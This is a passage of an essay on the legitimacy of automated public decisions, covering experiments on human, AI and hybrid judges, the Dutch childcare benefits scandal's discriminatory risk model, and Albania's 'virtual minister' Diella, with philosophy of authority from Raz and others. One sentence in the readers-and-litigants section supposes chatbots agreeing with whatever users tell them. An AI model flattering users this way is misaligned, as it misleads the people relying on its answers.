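People valued adding a human about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Wang and colleagues tested whether people value safeguards such as human involvement and appeals only because they correct mistakes. If so, an appeal should be worth more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than in one that rejects 10%, since three times as many people would need it. But the value of an appeal hardly changed, and the data rule out a change of more than about three percentage points. The value of a human role did not rise either. It was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest, although one of the two statistical methods did not confirm the decline.

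Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because the error rate strongly affected which system people chose. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a company that makes so many mistakes, or may suspect that a company offering appeals has a better system than its stated error rate implies. Applicants who believe either could care about correcting errors without their choices showing it.

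If AI screens applicants first, no person sees the applications it rejects, so the human cannot correct wrongful rejections. People preferred having a human see every application over having AI screen first by only three points, and the preference did not grow with the error rate. This suggests that protection from such mistakes was not their main concern.

These findings count against the prediction that greater accuracy will be enough for people to accept machine judges. Applicants wanted a human even when the stated error rates were equal. They may not have believed those rates, and their preference may not carry over to courts, because a defendant, unlike a job applicant, cannot go elsewhere. Still, the hiring study tests the role of accuracy better than the bail study does, because it told participants the error rates instead of asking them to guess.

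### A human with the last word

If people value a human role this highly, they might accept a court that keeps a judge in charge but lets a machine do much of the work. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested such hybrid courts in two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. The cases again concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human or an algorithm decided alone, or a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. The University of Hong Kong's summary of a talk on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), adds that the human's review was either thorough or brief.

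People rated the hybrid court about as fair as the human court even when the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones and AI decisions lower. Their experiment had only 264 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between human and hybrid courts.

Adding a human does not always have this effect. Wang and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues in which a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the decision was. They suggest that specifying who decides may matter more to people than specifying who supervises. That would fit the hybrid courts, where the human always had the final say.

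Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that their result creates a risk of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the public finds a brief review as fair as a thorough one, a government that cares only about public acceptance has no reason to spend judges' time on thorough reviews. A ten-second sign-off on each robodebt, for example, might have made that scheme seem fairer without stopping the false debts.

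The participants' view has some merit. Even a brief review leaves an identifiable person with the power to refuse, and Engin and colleagues think that public power requires such a person. But this power does little for a defendant if the judge never looks closely enough to find a reason to use it. Ratings of stories cannot show how often real reviewers catch a machine's errors.

### Who was not reassured

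The hybrid court fully closed the gap among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Greater dislike of machine judges among Black Americans does not by itself explain this difference. A 2025 summary of an earlier version of the research, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE), reports that the gap between human and AI judges was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, although people overall preferred human judges.

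Lower confidence in human judges could explain both findings, since people who expect less fairness from a judge would see less of it lost when a machine takes over. It doesn't explain as easily why a hybrid court would seem less fair than a fully human one. Black liberals may be more inclined to doubt that a judge who only glances at a biased recommendation will overrule it, and the dispute over COMPAS gives them some reason for that doubt. If that is why they rated the hybrid court less fair, they were judging human review by the errors it could catch, which the other participants mostly did not do.

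An average rating can hide this kind of disagreement. A court that cited its average as proof of public acceptance would be relying mostly on the views of groups that the human reviewer had reassured.

### Readers, litigants and the missing narrator

These experiments randomly assigned people to read about a judge or an algorithm, so a large difference in average ratings must come from who made the decision in the story. It is harder to know whether the same difference would appear among people with a case before a court.

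The people who read about John being refused bail had nothing at stake themselves. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people react differently when a decision is about them, and that fair procedure matters most to those who get a bad result. Defendants who lose might therefore care more about a hearing than these readers did. The job seekers' situation was more realistic, since they were looking for work and imagined being assessed themselves, but their choices were hypothetical and they could not reject both systems.

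The bail experiments also date from 2020 and 2021, when few people had talked to a chatbot that could answer an argument sensibly. Participants who read about speaking to a computer may have pictured something closer to a telephone menu. People today might rate such a hearing higher, or lower if they have seen a chatbot agree with whatever they told it.

People reading a story can also believe its narrator. Those who read about John knew that the algorithm was competent and its reasoning rigorous because the researchers told them so. Real litigants, like the Australians who received robodebt letters, have to judge a procedure without that assurance.

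A high rating is weak evidence that a process is fair, because the rating depends on what the narrator chooses to mention. A story about the South African grant could truthfully say that rejected applicants may appeal to a human tribunal, but omit that the tribunal could not consider new evidence. Readers would probably then think better of the scheme. A high rating also would not show that a court was entitled to let a machine set bail, because participants were judging the procedure, not whether anyone had authorised it.

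Behaviour can mislead in the same way, because people may use a system whose legitimacy they doubt. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers separately whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that used it. On a five-point scale, belief in its legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. An employer that only counted applications would miss those doubts. A benefits agency would learn even less from counting claims, because people who need a grant cannot apply to a different government.

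## Suspicion and trust in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who needed help with nursery fees also had only one government to apply to. In 2020 about 583,000 households received childcare benefit from a department of the tax office. During the previous decade the department had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Most of the damage came from officials and from the way they and the courts read the law. The department also used a discriminatory algorithm, which many accounts blame for the scandal.

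The benefit depended on trust from the start. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the department paid parents an advance within eight weeks, before it could check their claims, and recovered any overpayment later. Politicians had chosen this system knowing that people could abuse it. From 2011 the department put more and more effort into fighting fraud, especially after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

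### What the risk model did

A computer calculated each award and, once a month, turned the draft awards into formal decisions. Before each monthly run, the department held back a small number of drafts for an official to examine. From 2013, a risk model helped choose which ones. The department trained the model on past applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between home and nursery, to give every application a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications or, according to another of the department's accounts, all those above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below it.

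One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Dutch applicants with a second nationality counted as Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, although the department's director said this alone could never produce a high score. Records show the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it dated from 2013.

Nationality has some legal relevance, because a foreign parent can claim only if she lives in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model used nationality as an indicator and had none for lawful residence. A German registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian with a valid permit were both entitled to claim, and both got a higher risk score than a Dutch neighbour with the same details. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the department could have used lawful residence instead, and found the use of nationality discriminatory. It did not find enough evidence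 to call this racial discrimination.

The department removed the nationality indicator before anyone in charge had decided that using it was wrong. It did so because retraining showed that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. The indicator's earlier predictive value may also have been overstated. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the department had included it because of what past checks had found. If inspectors had checked foreigners more often or more harshly, they would have recorded more errors among them, and a model trained on those records would have repeated the pattern.

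### What officials and the law did

A high score could delay a parent's payment and prompt a letter asking for documents. An official then decided whether she was entitled to the money, but could not see which indicators had raised her score. If the official had known that the reason was a nursery far from her home, a phone call might have established that it was next to her workplace. Instead, the official knew only that the computer had picked the file, and had to look for something wrong without knowing what. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) describes this as a common problem in public services, where front-line staff often cannot find out why a system produced a result, and so cannot explain it.

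Many parents came under suspicion in another way, through their connection with a childcare business. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find people who organised benefit fraud, and it mostly investigated such businesses. A tip might concern a childminder whose hours were inconsistent, or several parents' accounts used from one internet address. Staff looked up the parents connected with the business, including their nationalities, and tabulated the results to see how similar the parents were. In one case they requested the details of every Ghanaian who had applied since the start of 2013. In their own summary, they reported no link between nationality and abuse. The tax office said that the team sometimes consulted risk scores for background but did not choose cases with them. Officials devised these searches themselves and ran them as ordinary database queries. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens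 found no evidence that the information on nationality had ever helped a fraud investigation.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs that the government now uses to recognise parents whom officials treated with bias. Each is something officials can do without a computer: stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, not asking again when something was missing, or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

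The department's reading of the law then made small faults ruinous. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the mother could prove payment of only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. If the department had adjusted the benefit to the costs she could prove, it would have reclaimed about €170. Under its reading, she had to repay the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed a proportionate one.

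The risk model made foreign parents more likely to face officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule. Even without the model, the fraud team would have investigated whole groups of parents, and those who failed its checks would have lost their entire allowance. If officials had not applied the rule, a false alarm from the model would mostly have meant a delay and some paperwork.

A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte became prime minister again after the next election. Two fines followed, both paid by one part of the state to another. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, for the nationality indicator and for the fraud team's searches. The minister accepted the findings.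 Nextens, a tax information service, reported a further fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of people whom the tax office suspected of fraud. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, €750,000 of this was for inaccurate data.

### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

Parents felt betrayed when the scandal came out. On Annette Baier's account in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), this is a sign that they had trusted in the department's good will and not merely relied on it. Baier argues that to trust someone is to let them look after something you care about, with some discretion over how they do it, and so to accept that they could harm you.

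Karen Jones argues in *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) that someone who trusts you expects not only general good will but also that you will be moved by the thought that they are counting on you. In the Dutch case, a mother who takes a job because the benefit will pay for the nursery is counting on the department. An official who realised this might ring her before stopping the money. The risk model could not take this into account, and adding an indicator for it would only have changed her score.

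If Jones is right, it seems to follow that people can rely on machines but not trust them. Trust involves expecting someone to respond to your dependence on them, and only a being that understands this dependence and gives it weight can do so. The risk model clearly could not do either. A language model is a harder case, because it can process a letter in which a mother explains what she stands to lose, and may change its answer. It is unclear whether the model gives her dependence any weight or only imitates the reply of someone who does.

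Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks the aim should be trustworthiness rather than more trust, since trusting a dishonest or incompetent institution harms people. She defines trustworthiness as competence, honesty and reliability, and wants people to have evidence that lets them judge who has these qualities. A risk model can be reliable, and in a sense competent, but honesty has to come from the people who describe and use it.

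### Trusting a ministry through its machine

A defender of automated government can accept all this and reply that people trust the ministry that issues a tax form and takes responsibility for it, not the form itself, and that a computer system is a more complicated form. This reply applies the institutional view to trust, and it has some support from sociology. Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, draw on research in which the public's acceptance of a technology depends on whether people think the institution running it is competent and will act with integrity.

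The Dutch parents' reactions fit this reply. They were angry at the tax office and the government rather than at the model. Under data protection law, the minister was responsible for the model.

A ministry can vouch for a form because its officials can read it. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that these answers had been wrong or incomplete. The authority also could not establish how often staff had run some of the nationality searches, because an employee had deleted the results, citing privacy rules. The tax office was either not competent to vouch for its systems, because it did not know what they held and used, or dishonest, because it did know. Either way, parents who trusted the department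 to handle their data fairly had misplaced their trust.

So the reply works only if the institution knows what its machine does and someone there can act on people's responses. The risk model did not meet this condition, because its users could not see the reasons for a score. However, the case is weak evidence that machines in particular destroy trust. The people on the fraud team could have understood that parents were counting on them and responded to that, but they did no better.

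Baier tests whether trust is morally sound by asking whether the relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. This test helps explain why exposure did so much damage. Parents gave the department their details believing it needed them to calculate a benefit. The department relied partly on parents not knowing what else it did with those details.

### What people need in order to distrust an institution

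Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) argue in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that a system of decisions is legitimate only if people have a rational basis for trusting it and a "meaningful ability to exercise distrust". Most decisions never get individual scrutiny, so people have to trust that decision-makers follow the right principles. They also need to be able to question decisions and expose mistakes.

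A Dutch mother who distrusted the department in 2016 could do little about it. She did not know she had a risk score, and the official handling her file could not have explained it. If she went to court, the judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule. Distrust had slightly more effect when it came from people with inside knowledge or official powers. In early 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the department, advised that it had acted unlawfully in one of its fraud cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman called the department's approach disproportionately harsh the same year. The data protection authority received a tip about spreadsheets of second nationalities in April 2017 and published its findings more than three years later.

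The Dutch state also had a separate system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), that combined government records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

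The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but objected that outsiders could not verify how SyRI worked. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The court held that a risk report significantly affected someone's private life even though it was not a decision about their benefits. It also saw a danger of discrimination, because the state had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods and nobody could check whether the safeguards were adequate without information about the model. The government did not appeal.

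The ruling did not cover the childcare model, but a parent with a high score from that model was in much the same position. The court's demand for verifiability resembles the publicity requirement, but it rests on the privacy of the people in the records. Disclosure alone would not have protected the parents, because a mother who learned that being foreign had raised her score would still have needed an official or a judge willing to do something about it. Andrews asks how a person would know about, understand, challenge and appeal a decision, and warns against assuming that human review will produce an ethical result.

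People outside the tax office still have limited reason to trust it. In August 2025 the data protection authority urgently asked the tax office for a plan to check whether its automated selection tools comply with the law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)).

Surveys suggest many people elsewhere are wary too. In a 2023 study of 17 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland and KPMG, about a third of respondents had little or no confidence in their government to develop, use and govern AI. Respondents had much more confidence in universities. In a 2025 study of 47 countries, 46% were willing to trust AI systems in general. Neither figure measures whether people's trust is well placed. If confidence in automated benefit checks had risen in the Netherlands in 2016, that would have been bad, because more parents would have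 believed untrue assurances. On O'Neill's view, a government with poor survey results should first ask whether people are right to distrust it.

### What suspicion does to the people under it

Because it paid benefits in advance, the department had to trust parents too. Jones describes trust and distrust as attitudes that shape how we read evidence. A missing signature looks like a slip if we trust the person who filled in the form, but like part of a fraud if we suspect them. The five signs of bias that the ministry now recognises mostly describe officials treating small faults as evidence of fraud. A score without reasons probably makes this worse, because it gives the official a suspicion that no particular fact can remove.

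Suspicion can also make people act in ways that seem to confirm it. A parent who is afraid of the department may leave its letters unopened, and the department sometimes stopped benefits because it had recorded no response.

A government that pays before checking has to check some people afterwards, and the Bulgarian fraud was real. Checking is compatible with trust if an honest person can clear the matter up quickly and lose nothing. The Dutch checks failed this standard because an honest parent could lose everything over a missing document. Choosing people at random would cast suspicion on none of them, although it would probably catch fewer errors than a good model.

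The debts could last for years. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Staat aansprakelijk tegenover kinderen van toeslagenmoeder* reports a court ruling of 25 November 2026 in one mother's case. The department had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, part of it correctly. At one point deductions left her with €1,359 of a gross monthly wage of about €3,718. The court held the state liable to her three children as well, but called the case exceptional. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reports that courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents in care since 2005. That figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

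### Compensation and the return of trust

The state has largely reversed its attitude in compensating parents. Assessors treat the parent's own account as the leading evidence, and parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000. According to official answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the average payment was about €40,400 and the total paid by the end of 2025 was just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. Assessors had finished almost all of these cases by then.

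Trusting parents this much has drawn criticism. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims. Palmen, the lawyer whose advice the department had set aside in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for compensation. She called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the mailing records show that the department sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent answered it. She refuses to reassess anyone because the state promised recognised parents that they could keep the money.

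Her point about the records is reasonable, but it means the ministry cannot show how many recognitions were right. There is still a good case for keeping the promise, because reopening the files would put genuine victims under suspicion again, and the truth is hard to establish partly because the state treated them poorly.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for losses beyond the standard payment. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied, and the ministry expected about 26,000 applications in total. It aims to finish by the end of 2027. One foundation that handles these claims was closing about 300 a month in September and needed to close at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. By a later parliamentary debate, the government was expected to miss its target (Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller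 toeslagenherstel*). Parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they must provide the evidence that the benefit debts caused the loss themselves.

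## Albania's virtual minister and the right to rule

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet in which a computer program called Diella was supposed to be a minister. He said that Diella would oversee public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys things like roads and medicines, and that tenders would become completely free of corruption.

Much of the dispute about COMPAS and AI judges concerned how well machines decide. In his announcement, Rama assumed that a machine could replace officials if it made better decisions than they did. Philosophers disagree about whether skill could ever give a machine a right to be obeyed.

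### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. The agency reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. By September 2025, Diella had handled about 972,000 interactions and some 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in UDN's *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆*.

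Rama argued for promoting Diella on the ground that software cannot be tempted. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he called it immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him saying in a later interview that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins. Albania does have a corruption problem. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites a count of 30 former senior officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases.

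President Bajram Begaj's decrees were more modest than the announcement. The first, on 12 September, named Rama prime minister, and the second, three days later, named his cabinet. Both also made Rama responsible for setting up and running "the virtual minister of Artificial Intelligence, 'Diella'", but neither appointed Diella to an office.

There is little evidence that Diella has been involved in tenders since. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj said that no public evidence showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, and called the announcement political communication bordering on public relations. In August Rama still maintained that Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews'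 *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Diella does clerical work. Its latest version, Diella 4.0, takes spoken requests, finds the right form and fills it in from data the state already holds. This saves people time, but it doesn't involve telling them what to do. If a pensioner wants a certificate, for example, Diella asks whether she will use it in Albania or abroad and then produces it.

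Parliament had already made some legal provision for a more powerful system. Brojka describes 2024 amendments to the procurement law that allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. They also allow AI to freeze a tender automatically after a complaint and unfreeze it after a response. The amendments do not specify how the state will buy or monitor such systems, or which institution is liable when one goes wrong. Brojka asked AKSHI about this but had received no answer when she published.

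### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry, had given the prime minister a responsibility found nowhere in the constitution or the law, and had bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, and the court published its reasons on 9 November.

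The court found that it had no way to rule on whether the arrangement was constitutional. The passages concerned one named person, Rama, so they were not general rules that it could review. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute about powers that belonged to other institutions. The court also could not check whether Diella was eligible to be a minister. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court regarded Diella as a platform that had no legal personality, could not act independently, and had not been appointed to the cabinet by anyone.

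This resembles *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, where a letter that was not a decision might have left nothing to challenge. Because Diella is not legally a minister, nobody can challenge its fitness to be one in this court. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. The majority had the better reading of the decrees, which never appointed Diella. But the dissenters had a point about what the public saw, since the government had put Diella on a large screen in parliament to address members as a minister.

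The majority did set out principles for later cases. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official to whom the law gives that power remains responsible for what the tool does. The state needs a clear legal basis for using AI in this way, must supervise it, and must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rules.

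Rama had said much the same at the United Nations two weeks before the ruling. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him saying that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. The government and the court had therefore both adopted the institutional view that Diella is a tool and people hold the power.

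### The people behind the avatar

That view depends on the people being fit to hold the power. In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, mentions alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. They have seized assets worth about €40 million.

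As of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the tenders under suspicion do not include the development of Diella. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that the former director later had to report to prosecutors regularly. The accusations may not hold up at trial. But Rama's argument has a weakness even if everyone at AKSHI is honest, because the people who choose a program's criteria could be bribed even if the program cannot. A Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted in 2025 that "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

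Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who says she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the state use them for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She learned that Diella had been made a minister when she watched the cabinet presentation. She has sued the government for €1 million, saying she never agreed to play a minister. The government says her claim has no basis. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar immediately but allowed the main case to continue.

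Strangers now address Bisha as "Minister Diella", and she told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar based on her might say in parliament. Her complaint is about personal data, but it also bears on authority. A ranking of bids looks like a calculation on a spreadsheet but like someone's decision when a woman in traditional dress reads it out, even though Bisha has decided nothing and does not know what the avatar will say next.

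### Raz's case for a machine's authority

Suppose the promised system arrives and works. It reads every bid, and audits carried out years later show that it picked the best one more often than ministers and their officials did. Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers the most promising argument that people should then obey it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz treats authority as a service that helps people to do what they already have reason to do. The theory has three parts:

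- The dependence thesis holds that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.
- The normal justification thesis holds that the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working out what to do for yourself.
- The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces some of your own reasons, and is not just one more reason to weigh against them.

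Raz gives the example of an arbitrator. Two people ask her to settle their dispute, and she should base her decision on the reasons that apply to them. Once she has decided, they should act on her ruling and stop arguing from those reasons, because otherwise there was no point in asking her.

An official choosing a firm to resurface a road already has reason to consider price, quality and whether the firm will finish on time. The dependence thesis requires the system to choose on the same grounds, which a system trained on past awards might not do. Brojka warns that if some of those awards were corrupt, the system will learn to prefer the firms that benefited from the corruption. Such a system could predict officials' choices perfectly and still have no claim to authority on Raz's account.

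If the system uses the right reasons, the normal justification thesis seems to support its authority. Raz accepts that an authority may be better placed to decide because it knows more or because it is less prone to bias or weakness of will. Rama's remark about friends and coffee is therefore the right kind of argument, but it needs evidence that the system chooses better bids.

The pre-emption thesis is harder to accept because it requires the official to set aside her own view of the bids, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that in 100 tenders the system finds the best bid 80 times and the official finds it 60 times. Both are right in 50 tenders, only the system in 30, only the official in 10, and neither in 10.

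| How the official uses the system | Tenders in which the best bid wins |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60 |
| Overrules it whenever she disagrees | 60 |
| Always follows it | 80 |
| Follows it except for five clear mistakes that she can correct | 85 |

If an official overrules the system whenever she disagrees, she gets the results she would have got without it. She improves on the system only if she can tell which disagreements she is right about. Raz points out that checking for clear mistakes does not require going through all the reasons again. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and a single decimal fraction and gets a whole number, you can see that the answer is wrong without doing the sum. An official could likewise notice, without comparing all the bids, that the winning firm went bankrupt last month. Raz leaves open whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds.

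In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz set out a further condition, that authority is justified only on matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for yourself. You might marry more happily if an expert chose your spouse, but most people would think the choice should be yours. Choosing a road contractor seems different. No official has a personal stake in making the choice unaided, and the public mostly wants a good road at a fair price.

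The condition matters more for the choices that come before the ranking. Someone must decide how much extra the state should pay to hire a local firm, or for a road that lasts five years longer. Raz framed his condition around individuals, but one can extend it to a political community, which may have good reason to settle such questions itself even if a machine would settle them better. The system's claim to authority weakens as it decides more of what counts as a good bid, and not only which bid meets the standard.

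Under Raz's theory, the system could have real authority, but much less than the title of minister suggests. It would have authority over procurement officials for the kinds of tender it handles better than they do. An official who judged bridge tenders better than the system would not have to follow its decisions on them. A losing firm might also have reason to accept the result, since its own view of who should have won is not neutral, but it could still appeal if it found a mistake. Skill at choosing contractors would not give the system authority to decide whether the country needs a road.

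In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Raz adds that a directive can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they should behave. This requirement could prevent the system from having any authority, because it isn't clear that a ranking of bids is anyone's view. The government could present the ranking as the ministry's view, but then the ministry would have the authority and the system would be its adviser.

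### Whether skill gives anyone the right to command

Stephen Darwall thinks Raz leaves out what separates authority from good advice. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines someone standing on your foot. You might tell the person that it hurts, which is a reason to move that any bystander could give. Or you might demand that they get off, which you are entitled to do because it is your foot. That demand presupposes that they are accountable to you, so you may blame them if they ignore it and forgive them if they apologise.

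Darwall later applied this idea to Raz's theory. Suppose you would save for retirement much more sensibly if you treated a financial expert's instructions as binding. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to order you to save, and you would not wrong her by spending the money. If he is right, a record of excellent choices would make it foolish for officials to ignore the tender system, but it would not give the system any right to their obedience.

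A defender of Raz can reply that the official is spending other people's money. She already has a duty to find the best bid, so if she ignores a system that is much better at finding it, she may wrong the taxpayers as well as being foolish. The system's output can therefore affect what she has a duty to do, but it doesn't follow that she owes the duty to the system. She would have to explain herself to her superiors, an auditor or a court, just as she would if she had ignored a reliable engineer's report. On this point Darwall's account seems to describe the case better.

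Scott Hershovitz raises a different objection in *The Role of Authority* (2011). He argues that authority has no single function, and that being able to perform a useful function does not by itself give someone authority. He looks instead at the roles people occupy, such as parent or teacher, and asks whether the practices that create those roles are justified. Players do not have to stop when a retired referee in the stands blows a whistle, even if he judges offside better than the referee on the pitch.

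Rama called Diella a minister, but the court found that the decrees had not made it one. On Hershovitz's account, that would matter more than how well it chose tenders. Legislators can create roles, though, and Hershovitz's objection would be much weaker if parliament passed a law that set up an automated tender authority, fixed its criteria and allowed appeals. He would still ask whether the new practice was justified. The dissenting judges would object only if the law called the system a minister, because they think ministers must answer for their decisions.

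On the relational view, no law could solve the problem, because a command requires two parties who recognise each other, as in Himma's account. One objection is that drivers obey a red light at three in the morning, although the light is aware of nobody. Himma could answer that they are obeying the people who put the light there and decided what red means. That answer works well for traffic lights but less well for a system whose ranking nobody chose or could have predicted. An official who must follow that ranking is either obeying something that cannot recognise her or doing something other than obeying.

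An official could follow the tender system the way a walker in fog follows a compass. The walker gives up her own sense of direction entirely, but nobody thinks the compass commands her. The arithmetic that supports pre-emption would still hold, but only as an argument about when to rely on an instrument. It could not explain why a losing bidder, who never chose the instrument, should accept the result.

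### Algocracy

The question for the bidder is whether the arrangement as a whole is legitimate. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for rule by algorithm, in which computer systems structure and limit the ways people take part in public decisions. He starts from the idea that legitimate decisions need both good results and a procedure that the people affected can understand and take part in. He worries that algorithms may collect data about people without their knowledge, but he worries more that people may be unable to follow the algorithms' reasoning. As such systems perform better, the case for using them grows stronger and less room remains for human participation.

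Danaher considers both resisting these systems and accommodating them, for example by requiring human review or using technology to improve people's understanding. He doubts that any of these remedies would be enough. Human review does little if the reviewer cannot understand the system either, and abandoning the system may lead to worse results.

But most people neither understand nor take part in procurement now. A bidder whose rival has bribed an official cannot see the grounds for the decision or argue against them. If the prosecutors are right about AKSHI, some bidders who tried to argue were threatened. A published scoring formula would let outsiders see far more. Danaher's argument is therefore strongest against complex learned models, and a government worried about algocracy could choose a simpler system even if it were slightly less accurate.

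The virtual minister should also be compared with honest human procurement. Almost any system would look good beside corrupt officials, who have no legitimacy to lose, so a favorable comparison with them does not show that the system is legitimate.

### Accuracy, acceptance and entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt's warning against confusing legitimacy with accuracy or public acceptance applies to almost everything Albania's government has said in support of Diella. The promise of incorruptible tenders is about the quality of decisions. The 972,000 interactions show that people use the service, and Diella's award at a summit in Dubai in February 2026 shows that the judges admired it. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, asks experts who would like to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" These arguments for Diella leave the same question open, because they don't explain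 who is entitled to award public contracts.

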